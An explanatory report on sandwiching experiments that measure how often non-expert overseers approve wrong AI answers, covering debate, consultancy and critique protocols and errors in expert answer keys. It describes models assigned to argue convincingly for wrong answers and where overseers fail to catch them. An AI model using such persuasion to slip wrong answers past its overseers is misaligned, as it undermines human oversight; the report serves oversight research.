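# Measuring false approvals in AI oversight with sandwiching experiments

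## What a false approval is and how a sandwiching experiment finds it

An oversight protocol is a fixed procedure by which an overseer, either a person or a weaker model, decides whether to approve an AI model's answer. This report concerns protocols in which the overseen model is more capable at the task than the overseer, so the overseer cannot simply work out the answer and compare. A false approval occurs when the overseer approves a wrong answer. A sandwiching experiment counts false approvals by having non-experts run the protocol on questions that experts can answer. The non-experts never see the experts' answers, which researchers use afterwards to identify the mistaken approvals.

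For example, a woman with no clinical training asks a language model whether she can take a common painkiller with her prescription medicine. The model replies that the two are safe together and gives a reason that sounds sensible to her. She asks twice more in different words, gets the same reply each time, and accepts it. A week later, a clinician reads the exchange and sees that the answer is wrong.

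This exchange is invented, but *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the same strategy as a first attempt that a group of non-clinicians might make. They would put the question to the model in many ways and accept only answers that it gives consistently and supports with reasonable-sounding evidence. The paper says this strategy is not guaranteed to succeed, and it includes a real exchange in which something close to it failed on a less serious question than a medical one. A participant had to say which leadership style produced the most work in a 1939 psychology experiment. The participant asked the model about two of the styles in separate conversations, so that one reply could not influence the next. The replies contradicted each other on which style produced the least work, but both placed authoritarian leadership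 below a more participatory style. The participant chose "democratic", but the correct answer was "authoritarian".

Neither exchange gave the overseer any sign that something had gone wrong. In ordinary use, people discover such an error through its consequences, if at all. To count these errors, researchers need a third party who can recognize a wrong answer and stays silent until the overseer has finished.

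### Cotra's proposal

The design comes from Ajeya Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems do what people intend. Cotra thought GPT-3, then a leading language model, had the potential to give better health advice than strangers on Reddit because it had been trained on a vast amount of text about symptoms and remedies. But GPT-3 tended to continue whatever text it received as a random internet user would, which made that advice hard to get. It was also unclear how people who knew less about illness than the model could tell whether it was giving the best advice it could.

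She suggested studying the problem on tasks where someone could still check the result. Researchers choose a task on which the model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another, so that its ability is "sandwiched" between the two. They then look for a way to help the less capable group reproduce the judgments of the more capable group. In one of her examples, expert software engineers first supply demonstrations and feedback, which the researchers use to train a model to write short functions. The researchers then try to match that model's performance with a process that people who cannot code can carry out. She proposed the same exercise for questions in economics or physics, and for translation between English and French with overseers who are fluent in only one of them.

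Cotra guessed that the less capable group would need several kinds of help. Other models could explain technical terms to them or summarize relevant papers. Researchers could split a problem among many people, or get the model to explain its behavior in simpler terms. They could also train the human workers and find ways to separate the workers' good judgments from their mistakes.

The experts may give no help until the end. Cotra later agreed with a reader that the experts should be completely absent from the training process, that no data from them should enter it, and that she should have emphasized this in her post. In the medical case, a developer could train the model on a large collection of advice written by doctors, and the model's advice would probably improve. But that would show only that doctors can teach a model medicine, not what non-clinicians can achieve without them. The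 purpose of the exercise is to prepare for tasks where nobody has the expertise that doctors have in this example.

The rule also gives a reason to expect the experiment's results to apply to stronger models. Suppose the tools that help the non-experts contain no expert knowledge and work in several subjects, for people of several levels of ability. Cotra saw no particular reason to expect such tools to stop working when a model goes from slightly less capable than the best humans to slightly more capable. She offered this as a starting assumption and was very unsure what work beyond sandwiching would look like.

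*Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on the overseer's own tendency to err, credits Cotra with proposing sandwiching but notes that Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell anticipated it in 2019.

### The inner loop and the outer loop

Bowman and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, turned the untested sketch in Cotra's post into an experimental procedure, with conditions for each of the three parties. The non-experts understand the task and want to do it well, but they lack some skill or knowledge they need to do it reliably. They may not consult the experts or anything the experts have written, so the non-clinicians in the medical example have no access to the medical literature. The model has most or all of the skill the task requires, but it performs significantly worse than the experts when simply asked to do it. The experts can judge the model's work and make an honest effort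 to do so.

The work then proceeds in two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts try an oversight technique on the model, revise it and try again until they are convinced that the model performs satisfactorily. The experts then examine the model's behavior for the first time and compare it with that of a model trained under their own careful supervision. In the outer loop, the researchers change the technique and repeat the inner loop. The outer loop ends when the researchers can judge whether any technique of the type under study is good enough for the task. If none is, they should be able to say how often the technique fails and how harmful its failures are likely to be.

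The non-experts leave the inner loop when they are satisfied with the result, which may be before it is correct. The research program aims for a technique that brings the inner loop to a correct result on the first attempt, because people who oversee a system more capable than any expert will have no outer loop to correct them.

In its full form, this procedure compares two models, one supervised by non-experts and one by experts, but does not count individual approvals. Bowman and colleagues relaxed the design for their own first trial. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and existing test questions with known answers replaced living experts. Without those experts, the researchers could not easily measure how well an expert could have made the model perform. But the test questions came with an expert answer key, a list of the correct answer to each question, which lets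 a researcher mark every verdict as right or wrong.

Some sandwiching experiments don't yield verdicts of this kind. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) keeps Cotra's three roles in a setting where users without software expertise direct a model, and the expert assesses how closely a finished document matches what the user wanted. To count false approvals in such a study, the researchers would first have to decide how close a match counts as correct.

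### Sorting verdicts by truth

Suppose that an overseer judges 100 answers from a model. The answer key shows that 90 of them are right and 10 are wrong. The overseer does not know this, and gives the following verdicts:

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 81 | 4 | 85 |
| Rejected | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The false approval rate is the share of wrong answers that the protocol approves, here 4 out of 10, or 40%. Most papers call this the "false positive rate", and many call the overseer a "judge". The true approval rate is the share of right answers that the protocol approves, here 81 out of 90, or 90%. The other 9 right answers are false rejections. Each rate is calculated within one column of the table, so neither depends on how many right and wrong answers the model submitted.

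Error among approvals is the share of approved answers that are wrong. It is calculated along a row of the table, and here it is 4 out of 85, or just under 5%. This is the figure that matters to someone deciding whether to act on an approved answer, like the woman with the painkiller. It is easy to confuse with the false approval rate, but the two can differ widely, and here the false approval rate is 40%. Error among approvals also depends on the wrong-answer share, the proportion of all submitted answers that are wrong. If half of the 100 answers had been wrong and the overseer had been just as good at telling right answers from wrong ones, he or she would have approved 45 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and error among approvals would have been 31%.

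Accuracy, the most familiar score, is the share of all verdicts that are correct. The overseer in the table approved 81 right answers and rejected 6 wrong ones, for an accuracy of 87%. An overseer who approved everything without reading it would be correct on all 90 right answers and score 90%, despite letting through all 10 wrong answers, 6 of which the first overseer stopped. When most answers are right, false approvals hardly affect accuracy because they can occur only among the few wrong ones.

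Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, report macro-F1 instead of accuracy, because accuracy would reward overseers that default to one verdict, and some protocols push overseers towards agreement. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for wrong answers and one for right answers. For wrong answers, F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of wrong answers that the overseer rejected (6 of 10 for the careful overseer) and the share of rejected answers that were wrong (6 of 15), which gives 0.48. The same calculation for right answers and approvals gives 0.93, so the careful overseer's macro-F1 is about 0.70. The overseer who approves everything scores zero on wrong answers and about 0.47 overall, so macro-F1, unlike accuracy, ranks the careful overseer higher. But macro-F1 combines false approvals with false rejections, so a reader who wants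 to know how many wrong answers get through needs the false approval rate.

### Consultancy, debate and critique

A false approval rate depends on both the overseer and the protocol, since the same person may catch more wrong answers with one kind of help than with another. Four protocols appear repeatedly in the literature.

In consultancy, the experimenters give one model an answer to argue for to the overseer, and usually that answer is wrong half of the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that everyday use has the same structure when a person decides whether to accept one model's answer.

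In open consultancy, the model chooses its own answer and then argues for it. Elasky and colleagues consider this a fairer baseline for other protocols, because the model never has to defend an answer it would not have given.

In debate, two models argue for opposing answers before the overseer decides. Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the protocol in 2018. In theory, the contest will bring out strong arguments.

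In critique, a critic model examines a proposed answer and reports faults to the overseer, who then judges the answer. Critics have helped people find faults in summaries and code, but they also report faults that do not exist.

The boundaries are not strict. Elasky and colleagues, for example, study a "proposer-critic debate" in which one model argues for its answer and a critic states whether it agrees, so the two models need not be opponents. Two studies of "debate" may therefore have tested rather different setups.

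Making a model argue for wrong answers can keep the experiment from being too easy, since a model that is usually helpful may give the overseers little deception to resist. Bowman and colleagues observe that in a debate, a model assigned a wrong answer is under pressure to present the most compelling evidence for it, which makes the test harder and more realistic. However, an assigned wrong answer may differ from the wrong answers a model produces by itself.

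### When verdicts become rewards

Much oversight research concerns training, in which developers collect verdicts on a model's answers, from people or other models, and use them as rewards. Training makes the model more likely to give answers similar to the approved ones and less likely to give answers similar to the rejected ones. A false approval rewards a wrong answer, along with whatever made it convincing, so the model becomes more likely to produce others like it, which the same overseer may well approve too. A false rejection leaves a good answer unrewarded, but other good answers are still rewarded. Elasky and colleagues make a similar distinction, saying that false approvals teach a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, whereas false rejections only withhold reward.

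False rejections can also do harm. If an overseer regularly rejects one type of right answer, such as a correct diagnosis that sounds unlikely to a layperson, training will steer the model away from the answers where its greater knowledge would have been useful. An overseer can avoid all false approvals by rejecting everything, but then the true approval rate is also zero and the model learns nothing from the verdicts. A false approval rate therefore means little without the true approval rate.

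Outside training, which of the two errors is worse depends on what the overseer will do with the answer. After a false rejection, the woman with the painkiller might have to phone a pharmacist, while a false approval could put her in hospital. But false rejection is the dangerous error when a patient dismisses a correct warning to seek urgent care.

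## Choosing the task and the overseers

The capability gap is the difference between how well the overseers and the model they oversee can do the task unaided. Without this gap, overseers can answer the questions themselves and will reject wrong answers under almost any protocol. The experts must be better at the task than the model, or nobody can tell which approvals were false.

Experts must also agree on the answers. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes research questions that fail this condition, such as how much an experiment on one AI model reveals about whether another is scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims). Splitting such a question into smaller ones helps, but experts will probably still disagree about some of them. An experiment that used the disputed questions would mark an overseer wrong for disagreeing with one expert, even if another expert would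 have agreed with the overseer.

Finally, the model has to be wrong fairly often, and its wrong answers have to convince some non-experts, because otherwise there would be few or no false approvals for the protocol to prevent.

### Three ways to make an overseer weaker

Researchers can recruit people who lack the relevant knowledge, give them too little time, or hide material that the model can read.

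Overseers who don't know the subject come closest to the situation that oversight research prepares for, because they may lack the concepts they need to follow an argument. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked non-experts to judge arguments by Claude Opus 4.5 about ten scientific and technological developments that few members of the public know well, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate about them, and chose again. Before the debate, 41.3% of the choices were right, somewhat below the 50% expected from guessing. To show that the model was more capable than its overseers, Carro and colleagues relied on general benchmark rankings, which they acknowledge are a limited measure. Such rankings don't show how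 often the model would answer these questions correctly.

The size of a knowledge gap also depends on what the overseers may look up. In the first of two studies in *Confirmation bias*, people working alone were right on 55% of two-choice questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, while the model was right on 75%. The second study used different questions from similar fields, many of them reworded so that nobody could find the answer by pasting the question into Google. Even so, ten people who searched the web without AI help were right on 73%, against 75% for that study's model, and the best two scored 90% and 88%. Ten people are a small group, but an experimenter who plans to let overseers use a search engine should also allow one when measuring the gap.

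Experimenters can weaken overseers by limiting their time on a task they could otherwise do. Similar people can supply the expert answers by working without the limit, which makes the answer key easy to produce, and the experimenter can widen or narrow the gap between overseers and experts by changing the number of minutes. This method can show whether a protocol helps busy people catch errors that they would catch with more time. But a hurried overseer still understands the material and can check any single claim that looks doubtful, so the results are weak evidence about answers that the overseer could not assess in any amount of time.

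Many debate experiments instead hide a source text from the overseer, usually a story from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice reading questions about passages of roughly 5,000 words. The debaters read the story and argue for different answers, while the overseer sees only their arguments and the passages they quote. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) uses a tool to mark quotations that exactly match the story, and instructs the overseer to trust only those. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), each person judges only one question per story, so that nothing they learn in one debate reveals the answer in another.

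Hiding the text gives the experimenter unusual control, because the experimenter knows exactly what the overseer lacks and can restore it by handing over the story. The gap also remains as the model improves, since even a brilliant overseer cannot recall a story they have never read.

However, the debaters' expertise in this setup comes from their access to information, as *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) states. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, notes that hiding information leaves the overseer's reasoning abilities intact. An overseer who reasons well may need only the right passage, and a debater defending the right answer has an incentive to quote it. The false approval rate may then depend more on how well the protocol retrieves evidence than on how well it helps the overseer check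 reasoning. With a long mathematical proof, by contrast, the overseer can see every line and still miss the faulty step.

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) takes the opposite view, arguing that the outcome depends more on reasoning skill when the overseer cannot consult the story, because the verdict has to rest on the quality of the arguments. This is a fair point about the debaters, who must choose and interpret evidence. But withholding the story doesn't make the overseer a weaker reasoner than the debaters, and the gap in question is one of reasoning ability.

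*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), a DeepMind paper, separated tasks with a hidden article from tasks in subjects such as mathematics and logic, where the stronger model's advantage lies in its own knowledge and skill. It found that debate did not significantly outperform simply asking the weak overseer when there was no hidden text. The overseers were language models, and people might have gained more from debate.

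### The 2022 experiment

In the first trial of sandwiching, Bowman and colleagues used a knowledge gap for one task and a time limit for the other. The first task used questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions from school, university and professional exams. The second used questions about stories from QuALITY. Participants could open the story but had only five minutes per question, while reading it through would have taken 15 to 30 minutes.

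The data-labeling company Surge AI recruited ten people, five for each task. Each person answered 100 questions with help from the model and a different 100 without it. The model was a 52-billion-parameter chat assistant that Anthropic had trained to be helpful. Participants could ask it anything and restart the conversation whenever they suspected it was defending an earlier mistake. For each question, they chose one of four answers and rated their confidence on a five-point scale.

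| Share of answers that were right | MMLU | QuALITY (five minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted people, average | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Unassisted people, combined vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model, average | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, combined vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

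The combined vote merges all participants' answers on a task and gives more weight to confident answers. The best prompting method had the model write out its reasoning 20 times and answer from the version that a second model rated highest. The expert figure for MMLU is a guess at what a committee of specialists would score, while the figure for QuALITY comes from people who had no time limit.

People using the model outscored both unassisted people and the model alone, beating the model's best score by about ten percentage points. On QuALITY the model was also clearly ahead of unassisted people, as sandwiching requires, but on MMLU its lead is doubtful. When asked directly, it scored the same as the average unassisted person. It moved ahead only when its prompt included five sample questions with correct answers, and even with the best prompting method it only matched the combined vote of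 the unassisted people. The MMLU result may largely show that two parties with different knowledge do better together, and a reanalysis in *Confirmation bias* also suggests this.

Access to the model also raised people's average confidence, from 54% to 80% on MMLU and from 38% to 75% on QuALITY. The combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the MMLU questions and 89 of the QuALITY questions. About 16 of these MMLU answers (19%) and about 11 of these QuALITY answers (12%) were wrong.

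If a maximally confident answer counts as an approval, these percentages are close to the error rate among approvals, because the denominator is the number of answers that participants accepted. A false approval rate would instead divide by the number of wrong answers the model proposed. This experiment doesn't provide that number, because participants chose among four options and could reach a wrong answer on their own, and the model could support different options in different conversations about the same question.

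The combined vote was wrong on 22 MMLU questions and 14 QuALITY questions. Based on the published figures, roughly 16 of the 22 errors and 11 of the 14 came with maximum confidence, so someone who acted only on the group's most confident answers would still have made most of its mistakes.

### What the exclusions and the revealed answers change

The table covers four of the five people on each task. Bowman and colleagues excluded the fifth because that person scored far higher than the others without the model. The two excluded people scored 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY, both above the model's best. Including them would raise the unassisted averages to about 63% on MMLU and 57% on QuALITY, and the MMLU average would then be higher than the model's score when the model is asked directly.

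Excluding people who outperformed the model makes sense, because they are not weaker overseers. But the researchers excluded them after seeing the scores, so the results describe people selected partly for doing badly alone. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it harder to observe cases where the model fails to help. With only four people left on each task, one unusual participant could also move the averages considerably. Screening people beforehand on separate questions, with a preset cutoff, would avoid the selection problem.

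The researchers also showed participants the correct answer after each question so that they would learn which strategies worked and try more of them. There is little sign that this raised accuracy, since participants using the model improved by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second halves of their work. They also answered the unassisted questions last, so any benefit from practice would have made the model seem less helpful.

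The feedback matters more when interpreting the participants' confidence. Real overseers have no outer loop, so they would have to decide for themselves when a method of questioning had become reliable. These participants could check their method against the truth up to 100 times and were still often certain of wrong answers. The experiment supports the claim that people can get better answers with an unreliable model than without it, but it does not show that non-experts can tell when those answers are good enough to use.

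### Why a project with non-programmers stopped

Researchers at New York University wanted a much larger gap than hidden stories could provide, so they had non-programmers judge questions about code. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots and explains why the group dropped the project in that form.

Each question showed a short function, an input and two possible outputs, and the overseer had to say which output was correct. Five non-programmers, who could search the web, judged ten debates and ten consultancies in each pilot. The first pilot used GPT-4 Turbo and fairly easy problems from the HumanEval dataset. The second used Claude 3 Opus and harder problems from the APPS dataset.

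The group included consultancy partly to test the setup. If non-programmers depended on the model, a consultant defending the wrong output should often have persuaded them. But the overseers were right in all ten consultancies in the first pilot and nine of ten in the second, compared with eight of ten debates in each pilot. The confidence averages in the post imply that consultants defended a wrong output in seven of the twenty consultancies and that the overseers rejected all seven, so their one mistake was rejecting a right answer. Seven cases are too few to establish a false-approval rate, since overseers who approved a third of wrong answers would still reject seven in a row about 6% of the time.

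The transcripts are more informative than the totals. They show consultants making arguments that a person could distrust without knowing how to program. One function counted the sentences that began with "I" and was given the input "Hello world". A consultant assigned to defend a count of 1 appealed to the function's "metaphorical analysis of sentence beginnings". In the second pilot, an overseer noticed a consultant claiming that 14 is less than 5.

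Claude 3 Opus also refused to help if its instructions hinted at misleading anyone, and on easy questions it sometimes switched sides and argued for the right output. It switched less often on harder problems, but the model defending the right output also made more mistakes on those. The group judged the setting invalid and did not treat the result as evidence against debate. The models knew far more about programming than the overseers, but they failed to use that knowledge to make wrong answers convincing.

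### How a gap closes

A task that suits one model may not suit the next. As models improve, they make fewer errors for an experiment to count. A model that answers 97% of 200 questions correctly gives only six wrong answers. Overseers also lose their advantages. In the 2022 experiment, participants learned to distrust the model's arithmetic and its long chains of reasoning, so they knew where to look for mistakes. *Confirmation bias* warns that an advantage based on knowledge the model lacks will shrink as models come to know more.

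Later work shows how quickly question sets become too easy for models. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, which studies debates about code, logic and mathematics, dropped several sets because models already scored as high as they could, given errors in the answer labels. One of these was HumanEval+, a relative of the set in NYU's first pilot. The paper also dropped APPS, the source of NYU's second pilot, because too many of the labels were wrong. The questions it kept included competition programming and olympiad mathematics, but these may not stay difficult for long either.

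There is no settled list of tasks on which experts still outperform the best models in 2026, and any list would soon be out of date. Ordinary exam questions are poor candidates. Experts may still judge open-ended research better than models do, but they also disagree most about it, so the tasks with the clearest remaining gap between experts and models may have the least reliable answers.

Researchers can get around this problem by giving the experts information that the model lacks, such as documents from a private case file. They can also choose questions that someone can settle without being more capable than the model, for example by running a program to see what it does. Or they can test oversight of an older model, which restores the experts' lead. But an older model may produce clumsier wrong answers than a current one, and the NYU pilots show how much that can matter.

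### What to measure in a pilot

Before the main experiment, a pilot should record:

- **The overseers' accuracy without the protocol.** They should have the same time, documents and web access as in the main experiment. On two-choice questions, a score near 50% leaves the most room for the protocol to help.
- **The model's accuracy under several ways of asking.** The experimenter should judge the gap by the best score, since a poor prompt can hide what the model knows.
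- **The experts' accuracy and agreement.** At least two experts should answer the same questions separately, without seeing the model's answers. They need to outperform the model and rarely contradict each other.
- **How often the model is wrong when left to choose its own answer.** This determines the size of the main experiment. Collecting 50 wrong answers from a model that errs on one question in ten takes about 500 questions.
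- **A lower and an upper reference point.** Where the overseer lacks a text or enough time, the pilot should also test people who see only the question and people who have the full text without a time limit. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* does this with and without the text. If the two scores are close, no protocol can make much difference.
- **How many wrong answers overseers approve in consultancy.** If they reject nearly all of them, the questions are too easy or the arguments too weak.
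- **How often the model refuses or changes sides.** A transcript in which the model abandons a wrong answer is no test of the overseer.
- **Each overseer's score on screening questions.** These questions should not appear again, and the researchers should fix the rule for exclusions before they see any results.
- **Leaks.** The researchers should check whether the questions are easy to find online and whether one question gives away the answer to another. They should also withhold the correct answers until the overseers have finished.

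## Building and checking the expert answer key

The measured false approval rate depends on the experts who made the answer key as well as on the overseer. If the key covers only final answers, researchers will miss approvals of bad reasoning. If the key contains mistakes, they may blame the overseer for the experts' errors or overlook errors that the experts and the overseer both made.

### Marking answers and marking reasoning

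The simplest key gives one final answer per question, such as the correct option in a multiple-choice test. For code, a set of hidden tests can serve as the key, and a program counts as right if it passes them all. Experts can also mark every step of the model's reasoning, or record and describe the first error.

A key of final answers is enough if people will use only the answer and not the argument for it. It fails when a model reaches the right answer by a bad argument and the overseer approves the argument too. Elasky and colleagues saw signs of this problem in pilot debates about mathematics. In one debate, the solution depended on a claim about which sequence maximizes a certain ratio. The critic accepted the claim without verifying it and moved on to the arithmetic. Because the final number was correct, approving the solution would count as a success under the key, even though nobody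 had checked the main step. Such cases led Elasky and colleagues to exclude mathematics with final-answer grading from their main experiments.

The difference can be large. The overseer in the first section's example approved 4 of 10 wrong answers and 81 of 90 right ones. Suppose 9 of those 81 right answers rested on faulty reasoning, and the reasoning for all the other right answers was sound. A key that records only final answers still gives a false approval rate of 40%. If the experts also count an answer as wrong when its reasoning is faulty, there are 19 wrong answers and the overseer approved 13 of them, or 68%.

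Rejections can also be right by luck. The same overseer rejected 6 wrong answers, but perhaps 3 of those rejections were for faults that did not exist. With a key that lists only final answers, researchers would credit the protocol with all 6 rejections, although it led the overseer to the real error only 3 times. An overseer who objects to imaginary faults may also do so in right answers, and may miss the real fault in the next wrong one. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) argue in *FindTheFlaws* that researchers cannot be as confident that a protocol will work on harder problems if they don't know which errors overseers identify.

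In their own data, a correct verdict often came with bad reasons. They had GPT-4 argue both for and against the correctness of 648 short programs, then asked programmers to look for faults in the arguments. The programmers found problems in 323 of the 648 arguments for the correct verdict.

### How experts annotated FindTheFlaws

FindTheFlaws consists of five datasets of long solutions and arguments, with expert notes on what is wrong in the flawed ones.

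Two of the datasets pair a correct solution with a deliberately corrupted one. Modified TheoremQA has 95 questions, mostly in mathematics, science and engineering. GPT-4 inserted an error into each expert solution, and the researchers checked and revised the result. Four of the corrupted solutions reached the correct answer by coincidence, so an answer key with only final answers would count them as correct. GPQA Diamond Plus has 191 difficult questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The researchers asked 20 specialists, 17 of them with relevant PhDs, for flawed solutions that could deceive a non-expert with internet access. Each solution also needed a clear first error that other specialists would recognize.

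For Python650, the set of programs that GPT-4 argued about, two programmers judged each program before reading any arguments. They had to support each judgment with four test cases that the program passed if they thought it was right, or one that it failed if they thought it was wrong. On 32 problems they disagreed with each other or with the researchers' original label, and a university lecturer in computer science made the final decision.

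CELS contains 452 arguments about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. Two or three reviewers assessed each sentence. A sentence counted as flawed if at least two of them objected to it and as ambiguous if only one did, which made 890 of the 4,843 sentences (18%) ambiguous. Marking each sentence gives researchers more information than marking only the final answer, but experts have more opportunities to disagree.

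Adversarial MedQA uses 319 medical exam questions, chosen so that GPT-4's answer contradicted the official key on 80% of them. Two clinicians answered each question and assessed GPT-4's answer without seeing the official key, spending a median of 29 minutes. On 97 questions, neither clinician chose the official answer. These questions may have been hard, the key may have been wrong, or the mostly British-trained clinicians may have followed different practice from the American exam. Recchia and colleagues could not tell which, and left them out of their evaluation.

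### Models as critics

In the conference version of the paper, Recchia and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on this material. Each model had to classify a solution as correct or flawed and identify any fault. A Claude model then checked whether the fault matched the one the experts had described. The table gives the best result on each measure, so results for different measures may come from different models. The first column is the F1 score for correct solutions.

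| Material | Right or flawed (F1) | Named the experts' fault | Expert comparison, same fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 0.94 | 80% | 34% |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 0.80 | 69% | – |
| Modified TheoremQA | 0.87 | 87% | – |
| Arguments about code, wrong verdict | 0.97 | 77% | 60% |
| Arguments about code, right verdict but faulty reasoning | – | 40% | 26% |
| Law, by sentence | 0.90 | 82% | 59% |
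| Lojban, by sentence | 0.90 | 87% | 87% |
| Surgery, by sentence | 0.94 | 82% | 85% |

The ability to detect that a solution is wrong turned out to be separate from the ability to identify the error. On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but worse at identifying the flaw. A researcher who chose a critic based only on its verdicts would have missed this difference.

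The lowest score, 40%, was for arguments that reached the right verdict through faulty reasoning. A key of final answers misses these cases, so a model that could find them would be useful. But the experts used for comparison matched the recorded fault only 26% of the time, so the key may be part of the problem. Even where an error occurs can be debatable. When OpenAI's o3 received both the correct and the flawed solution to a science question, it named the same first error as the specialists in only 79% of cases. An experimenter who scores overseers on finding the fault should therefore accept any real fault, including one the experts did not record.

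In the medical test, one clinician working alone named the recorded fault in 34% of flawed answers, far less often than the best model. Recchia and colleagues note that a panel might have done better. But a single clinician could not serve as the expert in a sandwiching experiment with that model, and the models tested date from 2024 and 2025.

### How mistakes in the key change the rate

Suppose that a model gives 1,000 answers and 200 of them are wrong. A protocol approves 10% of the wrong answers and 95% of the right ones, so its false approval rate is 10%. The experts, however, mislabel 5% of each group at random. They list 10 of the wrong answers as right and 40 of the right answers as wrong. The researchers then calculate the false approval rate from every answer that the key lists as wrong:

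| Listed as wrong in the key | Number | Approved by the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Actually wrong | 190 | 19 |
| Actually right | 40 | 38 |
| Total | 230 | 57 |

The measured false approval rate is 57 out of 230, or about 25%, when the true rate is 10%. Two-thirds of the apparent false approvals are right answers that the key marks as wrong. The gap is this large because there are four times as many right answers as wrong ones, so a 5% error rate in the key mislabels four times as many right answers, and the overseer approves nearly all of the mislabeled right answers.

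In general, let *w* be the wrong-answer share, *e* the share of each group that the experts mislabel, *F* the true false approval rate and *T* the true approval rate. If the key's mistakes are random, then:

measured rate = [*w*(1 − *e*)*F* + (1 − *w*)*eT*] / [*w*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *w*)*e*]

The formula gives a measured rate of about 14% if half the answers are wrong and over 50% if one in twenty is wrong. Evaluating a strong model, which makes few mistakes, therefore requires a more accurate key than evaluating a weak one.

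Errors in the answer key also make improvements look smaller. If a better protocol cut the actual false approval rate from 10% to 5%, the measured rate in the example would fall only from 25% to 21%. A protocol that approved no wrong answers would still have a measured rate of 17%.

Mistakes that the experts share with the overseers lower the measured rate instead. Suppose the experts made no random errors but learned the same outdated rule about drug interactions that most laypeople believe. The overseer approves 20 of the 200 wrong answers, as before, and 12 of those 20 follow the outdated rule. The experts list these 12 as right, so they count as correct approvals, and the measured rate falls to 8 out of 188, or about 4%. The experts might also list some right answers as wrong for contradicting the rule. The overseer would reject those answers for the same reason, which would lower the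 measured rate slightly further.

The effect of any single mistake in the key depends on what the overseer did with that answer:

| Mistake in the key | Overseer approved the answer | Overseer rejected the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer listed as wrong | Raises the measured rate | Lowers the measured rate |
| Wrong answer listed as right | Lowers the measured rate | Raises the measured rate |

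When experts mislabel wrong answers as right at random, the effects in the bottom row cancel out on average, because the count of wrong answers loses approved and rejected answers in their usual proportions. Randomly mislabeling right answers as wrong has a net effect, because a useful protocol approves most right answers, so most of the answers mistakenly added to the count are approved ones.

### Audits of widely used benchmarks

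Recent audits of expert-checked answer keys have found error rates far above 5%. In June 2026 the research organization Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the update addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch corrected 135 and removed 12.

Mathematicians had reviewed every FrontierMath problem before its release, and Epoch AI had estimated an error rate of about 1 in 20 from second reviews of a random sample. But in May 2026, Epoch AI reported in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, though human reviewers had not yet finished checking the results.

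A program marks FrontierMath by comparing the submitted answer with the one in the key. If the key's answer is wrong, the program fails every model that solves the problem correctly, and it passes a wrong answer only if that answer matches the key's. Such errors therefore mostly raise the measured false approval rate. *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch's announcement by the aggregator backlist, reports that the corrections raised models' scores and left their ranking broadly similar, which is consistent with this explanation.

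Hidden tests for code cause similar trouble. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 tasks in which a model must fix a problem in real software. When OpenAI created the set in 2024, three software engineers independently reviewed each candidate task. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a new audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests required a function named "get_annotation", but the instructions never mention that name. In another, the instructions described one fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also checked fixes for two others.

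Both flaws cause the tests to fail programs that do what the instructions ask. An overseer who reads such a program and approves it is right, but the researchers will record a false approval. The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model often failed, and tasks with broken tests are especially likely to be among them. If all the unaudited tasks were sound, about 16% of the 500 would be flawed. Anyone who builds a sandwiching experiment from questions where a model's answer was marked wrong by the answer key will concentrate errors in the key in the same way, as Recchia and colleagues may have done with their medical questions.

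OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. In 9.4% of the tasks, human reviewers chose inadequate tests, which pass incomplete programs, as the main flaw. If an overseer also fails to notice that a program is incomplete, the false approval is not counted. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, reports a separate audit which estimated that 15–24% of the full set is unsolvable. That range is lower than OpenAI's estimate, but it excludes tasks whose only flaw is that the tests are too easy to pass.

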